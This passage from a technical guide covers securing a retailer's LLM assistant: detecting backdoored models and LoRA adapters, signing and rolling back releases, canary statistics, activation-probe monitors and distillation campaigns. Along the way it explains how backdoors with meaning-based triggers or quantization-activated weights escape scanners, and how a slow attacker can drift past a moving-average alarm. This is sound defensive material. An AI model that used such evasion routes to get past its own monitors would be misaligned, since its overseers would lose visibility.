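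They also left out triggers that vary or depend on context, and assumed the backdoor came from fine-tuning. A model altered without training, like the one Pogorelec describes, has no poisoned examples to repeat, so step 1 would probably produce nothing useful. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that people insert to identify a model, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that also handle images. Microsoft sells security products, including malware scanning for models, but lists these limits and advises using the scanner as one defence among several.

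### Triggers based on meaning

An attacker can also tie a backdoor to a subject or situation instead of particular words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This suggests that models may not leak a trigger based on meaning as readily as a fixed phrase, although the test was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, which uses many different settings and then analyses the results.

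Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task. They already knew what the backdoor made the model do and tried to find the situation that triggered it. Their methods succeeded on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The retailer's worst case, a backdoor that approves refunds whenever a customer mentions a bereavement, would be hard to find with either approach because it has no fixed trigger phrase and honest customers would set it off too. Testers have a better chance of finding it if they write pairs of chats that differ in one respect, such as the reason for the return, and compare the refund decisions, though this works only for differences they think to test.

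### Scanning adapters

An adapter is small enough to examine without running it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a method for detecting backdoors in adapters made with LoRA, a common technique, using only the numbers in the adapter file. The method separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers left testing against attackers who adapt to the method for future work. An attacker who knows which patterns the method looks for could try to train an adapter without them, so it may work less well against such attackers.

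Security companies are moving into the same area. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presented a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the problem because, Techzine reports, its Falcon platform includes AI model scanning. Before paying for any scanner, the retailer should ask the vendor which base models it tested, how many clean and backdoored adapters it used, and how many false alarms the scanner raised. It should also ask whether the tests included triggers based on meaning and attackers who knew how the scanner worked.

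The retailer can then run its own trial of the scanner. An engineer trains ten adapters with harmless backdoors, such as answering in rhyme when a certain subject comes up, and mixes them with ten clean ones. The engineer should use several kinds of trigger and not tell the vendor what they are. If the scanner finds all ten backdoors, the retailer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 74% of backdoors like those. If it flags none of the clean adapters, the retailer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 26%. The retailer should keep the ten backdoored adapters in the development environment and add their hashes to the live servers' blocklist.

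## Signing, releasing and reversing updates

It is safer for the live servers to load only releases that the retailer has signed than to rely on a blocklist. A blocklist keeps ten known backdoored adapters off the servers, but the servers would still load any other file that an intruder put in the release folder.

### How to sign a model

A model is usually a folder containing weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing each file separately leaves a gap, because someone could combine genuine weights from March with genuine settings from June and every signature would still be valid. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format that covers the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it for any type of model. The retailer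 would use it like this:

1. A program computes the hash of every file in the release.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The signer signs the manifest. The program saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The signing service records the event in a transparency log.
5. Before loading the model, each live server checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It then recomputes the hashes and refuses to load the model if any of them differs from the manifest.

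Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the last step on a small IBM model. Deleting one settings file from the signed folder made verification fail, even though the weights were unchanged.

If one processor core hashes a gigabyte a second, it takes 2 minutes 20 seconds to hash the 140-gigabyte base model and a fifth of a second to hash the adapter. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, suggests hashing the files, or parts of very large ones, in parallel. It also recommends checking a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the copy on disk between the two checks.

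### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The retailer could sign with one private key and keep it for years in its hardware security module. If a thief gets such a key, replacing it can be very expensive. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) describes a maker of devices that store cryptocurrency keys. A breach of the company's website exposed the key it used to check that devices were authentic, so counterfeits could pass the check.

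Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to keep a signing key. Its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job prove its identity with a token and receive a certificate that ties a newly made key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, typically about ten minutes, and the job then discards the key. Servers can still verify the signature a year later, because the log entry proves that the job signed while the certificate was valid. The retailer's training machines have no internet connection, so the retailer would have to run a private copy of Sigstore, which the OpenSSF format allows.

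Attackers can then target the identity instead of the key. npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, lets a project's build system publish under its own identity. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub project name could publish to more than 1,500 packages. npm had tied publishing permission to the project's name, which someone else can register later, rather than its permanent ID. The retailer should tie signing permission to the project's permanent ID.

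The signing software can have flaws too. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed that an attacker with a single stolen identity token could have forged Sigstore signatures indefinitely, even after the certificate expired. Sigstore's maintainers had shipped fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the problem. The fixes help only organisations that install them, so the retailer has to list its signing and verification tools in its bill of materials like any other package.

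### Why not just publish the hash?

Nesbitt (2026) concedes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a signature adds almost nothing visible on an ordinary day. A hash on a separate, well-guarded web page exposes later changes to a file. But it doesn't establish who approved the file, so anyone who can edit the page can get a malicious adapter accepted. The page also has to deliver a new hash safely for each of the year's 52 adapters, whereas the servers need to be configured only once to accept a particular signer's signature.

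The log lets the owner of an identity notice when someone else uses it. Suppose a thief signs an adapter with the training job's stolen token. The signature is valid, but the servers accept only signatures that appear in the log, so the thief has to leave an entry there. A program that compares the log with the retailer's list of approved releases will find that this entry matches no approved release. The tool rekor-monitor does this kind of checking for Sigstore's log. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* adds that searching for every use of an identity can help its owner work out when a compromise began.

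Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log provides far less security if nobody monitors new entries. To test the monitoring, an engineer can sign a harmless file outside the normal process and time how long the alert takes. If the log is private, the retailer should also send the log's root hashes to the outside auditor, as it does for the audit trail.

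### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but still labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, which signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. This requires no work from authors, but an intruder in the site's signing system might be able to sign as any author.

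Checking signatures depends more on the user. NVIDIA puts a "Signed" badge on its models and explains how to verify one with free software. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave users to enforce verification when they deploy a model. It introduced an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, that checks a program's model and stops the program from starting if the check fails. The add-on was an early alpha version and acted only on programs that carried a particular label when they started, so an engineer who forgot the label got no check and no warning. If the retailer uses a tool like this, it should test whether a program with an unsigned model and no label can start.

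A server can apply other rules at the same point. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows a group of servers refusing a validly signed model because of its licence. The retailer could similarly refuse any release that contains a pickle file.

If the base model's developer doesn't sign its files, the retailer can test its own copy and then sign it. That signature proves only that the copy hasn't changed since it was signed.

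### Signed but still poisoned

In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first versions came out of the project's own release process and carried valid signed statements about their origin. The attackers later used a leaked token to upload more versions, which had no such statements. This difference helped investigators separate the two groups, but the signed statements didn't protect anyone who installed the earlier versions.

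Signing would not have stopped the Monday attack, because the retailer's own training job produced the third adapter, which would therefore have had a valid signature. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and recommends adding signed statements about how the producer made the model and how it scored in tests.

One way to organise these statements is in-toto, a framework that Nesbitt considers the most important idea in this field. A pipeline's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each step may take from earlier ones. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files.

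| Step | Who signs the record | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data approval | Second data engineer | Proposed dataset | Approved dataset |
| Training | Training job | Approved dataset, base model, training code | Adapter |
| Testing | Test machine | Adapter, prompt, test questions | Scores |
| Release | Two release staff | Adapter, prompt, scores | Signed release manifest |

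A checking program then confirms that the hashes match from one step to the next. The check fails if someone swaps the dataset after approval, because the training record contains the wrong hash, or if staff test one adapter and release another. Nesbitt applies the idea to the XZ backdoor, which was in the archive that people downloaded but not in the project's public source code. Requiring the two to match would have exposed it.

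Poisoned records that a reviewer approved in good faith will pass every check in the table. A hijacked test machine can sign false scores. Nesbitt's answer to hijacked build machines is to have two independent machines build the same source and compare the results. This comparison is harder for training, because repeated runs on identical data often produce slightly different weights. The retailer can instead have a second machine, with a different administrator, repeat the tests on the same adapter.

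The training records become more useful once someone discovers poisoned data. When the labelling contractor reports the 400 bad examples, the retailer can configure its servers to reject any adapter whose training record lists dataset version 12, 13 or 14.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the weights the developer signed. Quantizing stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At four bits a weight, the retailer's 140-gigabyte base model would shrink to about 35 gigabytes. A third party often makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

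Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether an outsider could verify such copies by recreating them from the original. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections in one popular format on Hugging Face, 198 contained usable files, and none recorded enough information to repeat the process exactly. None described the software environment that produced the file, and the format has no field for it.

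A signature doesn't prove that a compressed copy is faithful to the original, because a dishonest maker can sign a backdoored copy. Only someone who repeats the compression and gets the same hash can confirm that it is faithful. This is often possible with better records. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, in some cases, the exact compression recipe, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four collections bit for bit on one common type of processor.

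If the retailer wants a smaller base model, it should compress the signed original in-house, record the settings and sign the result. It should run all its tests on the compressed version, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. Repeating the compression would not reveal the attack, since it would produce the same bad copy.

### Prompts, filters, tools and documents

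An engineer can change the assistant's behaviour more by editing one sentence of the prompt than by training on a week of new chats. The retailer should treat that edit as an update and sign, test and approve it. It should do the same for changes to retrieval data, the documents (such as help pages) that the assistant looks up before it answers.

| Part | A change that could do harm | What to test |
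|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "If photos show damage" becomes "if the customer reports damage" | Pairs of chats with and without photos |
| Filter | A stricter cutoff blocks honest complaints, or a looser one admits attacks | Ordinary chats and saved attacks |
| Tool permissions | Someone lets the assistant send email | Every action it should not be able to take |
| Retrieval data | A help page promises refunds for 90 days instead of 30 | Questions about each edited page |

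The simplest arrangement is one manifest for the whole assistant, listing the base model, adapter, prompt, filter, tool permissions, help pages and server software. Any change to these parts gets a new release number, even a spelling correction that needs only a quick check. Where possible, each release should change only one part. If the adapter and the prompt change together and failures rise, nobody will know which change caused the increase.

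Live order data changes every second, so this arrangement can't cover it. The refund system's own checks have to handle it.

Some companies let staff edit the prompt on a web page that feeds the live assistant directly, which bypasses the signature. To check for such shortcuts, an engineer can change one word of the prompt on a test server and restart the server, which should then refuse to load the release.

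### From tests to full release

A new version goes through security tests, approval, a canary release and then wider release. The canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version. Approval comes after the tests so that the approvers can read the results, and before the canary release because even 1% of the retailer's traffic is 10,000 real requests a day.

| When | Step | The release continues if |
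|---|---|---|
| Monday | Train the adapter and sign the training record | The dataset matches the approved one |
| Tuesday | Run saved attacks, refund-cap tests and permission tests | The results meet the pass marks |
| Wednesday | Two people approve the exact manifest; 1% of customers get the release | Failures stay within the agreed limit for a full day |
| Thursday | 10% of customers get it | Failures and refunds stay within their limits until Monday |
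| Next Monday | Everyone gets it | |

The retailer delays the last step until Monday because fewer people are around to notice a problem at the weekend. It picks customers for the canary at random and keeps each one on the same version so that no conversation switches models halfway through.

### How many requests a canary needs

The retailer first needs to define failure so that a program can count it. It might count a request as failed if the server returns an error, the customer asks for a human, or the refund system rejects what the assistant asked for. Suppose 1.0% of requests fail with the current release, and the retailer wants to know whether the new one raises that to 1.5%.

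Some difference will appear by chance even if the releases are equally good. The usual compromise is to accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't real, called the 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called 80% power. The number of requests needed for each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the retailer's figures:

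- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.024675
- (0.015 − 0.01)² = 0.000025
- n = 7.84 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 7,700

In 7,700 requests, the old release would produce about 77 failures and the worse one about 116. At 1% of traffic, the canary receives 7,700 requests in under 19 hours. It should still run for a full day, because users may ask different questions at different times of day.

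Smaller differences take much longer to detect.

| Rise in failures | Requests per version | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 19 hours | 2 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 42,700 | 4 days | 10 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 16 days | 39 hours |

The canary also limits the damage before the retailer detects a problem. A rise in the failure rate to 1.5% would cause 5,000 extra failures a day if the new release served all traffic, but only 50 if it served 1%.

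Staff who check the figures ten times during the day and stop at the first worrying difference raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. They should decide beforehand when to check, but stop at once if even one address leaks. Treating every request as independent also makes the result look more certain than it is, because one frustrated customer may cause five failures in a row. The retailer can instead count each customer once and run the canary for longer.

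Refunds are rare, so detecting a change in their rate requires the larger canary. The assistant pays about 300 refunds a day, or about three at 1% of traffic. Even a doubling of the rate takes about 78,000 requests per version to detect, which means nearly eight days at 1% of traffic but less than a day at 10%.

A canary release is a poor way to find a backdoor. Like ordinary tests, it will probably never include the trigger phrase, and an attacker can wait until everyone has the new release before using the phrase.

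### Replaying old releases

An old release's signature remains valid. After the retailer recovers from the Monday attack, an intruder who cannot sign anything could copy the poisoned ninth adapter back into the release folder, along with its genuine manifest. The servers would accept it, and the secret phrase would work again. The same method can bring back server software with a flaw that the retailer has already patched.

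Nesbitt explains how The Update Framework, a design for software update systems, prevents this with version numbers that can only go up and signed statements that soon expire. The retailer can adapt the idea in four steps:

1. Every release manifest contains a release number, and the signing service never signs two different manifests with the same number.
2. Release staff sign a statement of the lowest release number that servers may load. They can raise this minimum but not lower it, and each server remembers the highest minimum it has seen.
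3. An online program signs a confirmation every hour that the statement is the latest one.
4. A server refuses to load any release below the minimum. If the confirmation is more than an hour old, it loads nothing new and raises an alert, but keeps answering customers with the release it already has.

The hourly confirmation protects a newly rented server, which starts with a blank disk and has no stored minimum. Without it, an intruder could give that server last year's statement. The key that signs the confirmations has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, so its authority is very limited. Someone who steals it might keep an outdated minimum in force on new servers, but couldn't sign a new adapter.

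### Going back safely

Sometimes the retailer wants to restore an old version. Suppose release 47 goes to everyone, the minimum accepted version rises to 47, and the assistant then starts giving wrong delivery dates. Release 46 worked well, but the servers now reject it. Lowering the minimum would also let an intruder restore release 46 with all its flaws. The retailer instead reissues the old weights under a higher number.

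| Release | Adapter hash | Minimum after full release | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 9c41…e07b | 46 | Worked well |
| 47 | 5ab2…90cd | 47 | Gave wrong delivery dates |
| 48 | 9c41…e07b | 48 | Same adapter as 46, with a new manifest and signature |

The servers accept release 48 and still refuse release 46, even though both contain the same adapter, because they compare the release number in the signed manifest. The retailer can therefore restore the old adapter without restoring the rest of release 46. If release 47 also included a security patch for the server software, release 48 keeps the patch. Nobody has tested the old adapter with the patched software, so the engineers should rerun the saved attacks and the refund tests before deploying release 48.

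Rolling back during a canary is quicker. The minimum stays at 46 until release 47 has reached everyone, so the canary servers can reload release 46 immediately. The retailer then blocks release 47 by its hash.

An attacker might abuse this procedure, for example by reporting a fake fault to make the retailer reissue a release with a backdoor. Reissuing should therefore need two approvals, and the signing service should refuse any file on the blocklist. The retailer also has to remove the faulty release's chats from the holding area for new training data, using the release number in each record to find them.

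Practicing reversals matters because the first real one will probably happen under pressure. Every few months, engineers can try to load an old manifest on a test server, which should fail, then reissue the same adapter under a new number and time the process.

### Urgent patches

Full testing and both canary stages take about a week. That is too long if criminals are already exploiting a flaw, but an untested patch can break the assistant for everyone. The amount of testing before release should depend on what the patch can change.

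| Change | Before release | Canary | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a file or switching off a tool | Confirm that the block works and ordinary chats still get answers | None | Review the next working day |
| Security patch to server software | Saved attacks, refund cap and permissions | 10% for two hours | Full tests within two days |
| New adapter, base model or prompt | Full tests | 1%, then 10% | Normal monitoring |

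A patch to the server software doesn't change the model's weights, so its most likely faults are crashes and broken connections, which show up quickly. By the arithmetic above, two hours at 10% of traffic are enough to detect a rise in failures from 1.0% to 1.5%. A new adapter can have faults that nobody notices for weeks, so it should never take the fast route. If the current adapter is dangerous, reissuing an older one is faster than training a replacement.

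The quickest safe response is often to disable a feature. The retailer can switch off automatic refunds within minutes and send the day's 300 or so refunds to its staff, which gives the engineers time to test a proper fix.

The maintainers of the Go programming language made a similarly narrow change on 20 October 2026. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) describes an urgent update that made Go reject eight keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. A short list of blocked keys has few ways to go wrong, but the maintainers mentioned only "specific security concerns", so users had to decide how quickly to act without knowing how serious the danger was.

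The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) adds that the block takes effect only after developers rebuild their applications. A company could install the update on its build machines, mark the job as done and keep running the old programs. The retailer should use its bill of materials to find every Go program it runs, rebuild them all, and then check which version of Go built each program on its servers. It should also rebuild any older release before reissuing it, because its programs still accept the eight keys.

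## Detecting anomalies in a running system

A rebuilt, tested and signed release can still face an attack that nobody tested for, so the retailer also has to monitor the assistant while it runs. Anomaly detection compares current activity with an expected pattern and raises an alert when they differ. Searching training data for outliers works the same way, but staff can take days to review flagged records, while a live alert may need a response within minutes.

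### Four things to watch

| What to watch | Normal pattern | Signal | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Staff log in during working hours; training machines contact only internal storage | A token appears on a second machine; a machine tries to reach an outside address | An engineer replaces a server; a new package checks for updates |
| Use of the interface | Most customers send a few messages, at scattered times | Hundreds of accounts send near-identical questions together | A courier strike makes thousands of people ask the same thing |
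| Inputs and outputs | The assistant refuses 2% of requests and pays about 300 refunds a day | Refusals climb, or one odd phrase keeps preceding refunds | A product recall, or a reworded prompt |
| The model's internal activity | Scores like those of ordinary chats | Scores like those of known attacks | A customer pastes in a scam email and asks whether it is genuine |

An attack may show up in only one of these places. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so someone who only read chats could easily have missed it. Anthropic says broader checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these.

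A model's internal activity consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Engineers train the probe on chats labelled harmful or harmless.

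Probes take little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-weight model would need 8 billion. The retailer can use a probe because it runs its own model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the activations.

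### Rules, baselines and learned detectors

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition holds, for example when a training machine tries to reach the internet. Rules are easy to check and explain, but they catch only what someone thought of. They can also raise false alarms. The retailer could raise an alert whenever a reply contains one of the 50 eight-digit codes it planted in the training data. But its order numbers also have eight digits, so if each of a million daily replies quoted an order number, one would match a planted code by coincidence about every two days. The retailer should therefore never assign those 50 numbers to real orders.

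A statistical baseline compares a count with its own history, so it can reveal a change that nobody predicted. If refunds were independent of one another, a daily average of 300 would have a standard deviation (the typical variation) of √300, or about 17. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off above 352 refunds. Real refunds bunch together after weekends and sales, so the retailer should compare Mondays with Mondays and allow a wider margin. Even a well-set alert goes off by chance about one day in 740, so a team that watches 200 independent measures would get a chance alert roughly every four days.

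A learned detector, such as a probe or a language model that reads chats, can recognise an attack in wording that no rule covers. But it needs labelled examples, its decisions are harder to explain, and it may fail on traffic unlike its training data. The retailer should use rules for events that must never happen, baselines for counts, and learned detectors only for text and activations.

### Why most alerts are false

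Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, 20 of them malicious. Even if a detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day and only 18 real ones, because harmless requests are so much more common.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a day | 20 | 999,980 |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | About 1,000 |
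| Still flagged after a second check | About 16 | About 20 |

Fewer than 2% of the detector's alerts are real. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take 85 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 11 people. They would soon learn to dismiss alerts without reading them.

The table's second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. Staff then have 36 alerts to read, nearly half of them real, which takes three hours. But the system misses four attacks instead of two. Reducing the first detector's false alarms helps far more than improving its detection rate. Perfect detection would add two true alerts, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones.

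Rejecting 98% of the false alerts is hard because all of those requests already looked suspicious to one detector. A second detector trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate model agreed less closely than those of two separate models. Combining the probe with one model also stopped more attacks than combining the two models, and used less computation. The retailer's second check could use different information, such as the customer's order history and the courier's delivery record.

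### What published monitors achieve

Anthropic's classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version checked all traffic with separate models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced an earlier design with a two-stage monitor. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes and sends suspicious ones to a separate model. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the separate model at 45%. They ran the monitor on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate model, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

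Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a probe to look for requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, 8% in one version, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried to do without a second stage. Their probe has about 350,000 weights and uses a running memory of earlier messages in the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages.

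| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | One serious failure in about 198,000 attack attempts | 0.05% of traffic refused, rightly or wrongly | 3.5% of the previous system's |
| Kramár and colleagues | Lower combined error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Counted in the combined error | About 1/50 of Flash alone |
| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless test sessions; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% less output with an extra GPU, 4.8% less without |

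These systems look for different things in different traffic, so the rows don't show which is best. The evidence that Anthropic's new monitor uses less compute is strong. The evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker, because the previous system had only 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new monitor would be expected to produce 3.7 failures, and luck alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which figure is used for the older design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new monitor's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025, but in their own side-by-side figures the older design refused only 0.073%.

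Kramár and colleagues note wide error margins and say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, and the share that succeeded without raising an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker received no feedback from the probe, and at least one attack still got through on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. An AI judge labelled both the training and the test passages, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that judge. Adding a fifth GPU to four reduces the output per GPU by about 20%.

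Kimi K3, a separate model that read the text, caught only 72.7% of the harmful passages but flagged just 0.03% of the ordinary coding sessions. This suggests it could serve as a second check, although it scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

If the retailer refused 0.05% of its requests, it would turn away 500 a day, of which at most 20 would be malicious. It also lacks a million labelled passages, so it could start with an existing text model and its testers' saved attacks.

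### When a threshold fails on real traffic

Developers often rate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random malicious case above a random harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Gao monitored a small AI agent that read text containing planted instructions and tried each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an attack. Two related monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the 38 cases of obeyed attacks fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, but the AUROC alone would not have revealed either problem.

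Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated tries raise an attacker's chance of success. At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks is 40%. The retailer should therefore decide whether its limit applies to a message, a conversation or a customer.

The retailer also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. Gao's minimum follows from the same arithmetic as the bounds on clean test results. At 95% confidence, the retailer needs 59 independent examples for a false-alarm limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Messages from the same conversation don't count as independent examples. The retailer should repeat this calibration for every new adapter, because an adapter changes the activations that a probe reads.

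### Catching slow changes

A daily limit can miss a small, lasting change. Suppose the assistant normally refuses 2% of requests and an alert goes off at 4%. If attackers start trying out phrases and refusals rise to 3.5%, the alert does not go off, although the assistant now refuses 15,000 more requests every day.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one day to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

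Here xₜ is the refusal rate on day t, μ is the normal rate and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never drops below zero, so a month of low refusal rates can't hide a later rise. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. The retailer sets μ at 2%, k at 0.5 percentage points and h at 2.5.

| Day | Refusal rate | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 2.0% | −0.5 | 0 |
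| 1 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 3.0: alarm |

The allowance determines which changes the test ignores. A lasting rise to 2.6% would raise the alarm on day 26, but a rise to 2.4% never would. A smaller allowance catches smaller changes but produces more false alarms. The retailer can choose an allowance by running the test on last year's figures and counting how often the alarm would have gone off. It should also run a second sum to detect falls, because refusals may drop when a filter stops working.

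Customers' habits change, so many systems keep recalculating what is normal. An attacker who moves slowly can exploit this. Suppose μ is the average of the previous 30 days, and the attacker sends 300 more refused requests each day than the day before. The refusal rate then rises by 0.03 percentage points a day. The 30-day average lags 15.5 days behind, so today's rate is never more than 0.465 points above it. That is less than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. After 100 days the assistant refuses 5% of all requests without triggering an alert. With μ fixed at 2%, the alarm would have gone off on day 30.

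The retailer can keep the moving average for seasonal changes and run a second test against a fixed month whose records staff have checked. Only a person should be able to change the fixed reference. An engineer can test this setup by feeding an artificial slow rise into a copy of the detector.

### Copying a model through its interface

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. The competitor only has to send questions and save the replies, so limits on outgoing files don't prevent this.

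In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed the largest, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July, to Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier Anthropic claim that Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

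Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts shows why the copying was hard to spot.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests for ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

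A limit of 500 requests per account per day would have affected only Alibaba's peak traffic, unless a few accounts sent most of the requests. Detection therefore depends on linking accounts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt, each harmless on its own. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so it can act against them all together.

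In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a reduction in harvested data of around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that a two-stage classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests and that Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of an attack.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic identified the labs from network addresses, request metadata and similar clues, in some cases with confirmation from other companies, but it has not published the underlying records. The account networks also carried unrelated customers' requests, and outsiders cannot tell how accurately Anthropic separated them. The 90 to 99% reduction covers only the copying that Anthropic recognises, so an undetected campaign would not appear in the figures before or after.

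Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses and cites the attacks to argue for export controls on chips. But it reportedly gave up meaningful revenue by turning the copiers away, which suggests that it trusts its own detectors.

The retailer has less to lose, since anyone can download its base model. The retailer can still use the same signals to detect refund fraud by linking accounts that share a payment card, a delivery address or an unusual schedule.

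### Who receives an alert

Each alert needs a named recipient, a deadline and a decision made in advance about what the system may stop without asking.

| Alert | Who receives it | Response within | What stops automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token appears on a second machine, or a machine tries to reach an outside address | Security engineer on call | 15 minutes, day or night | The token or the connection |
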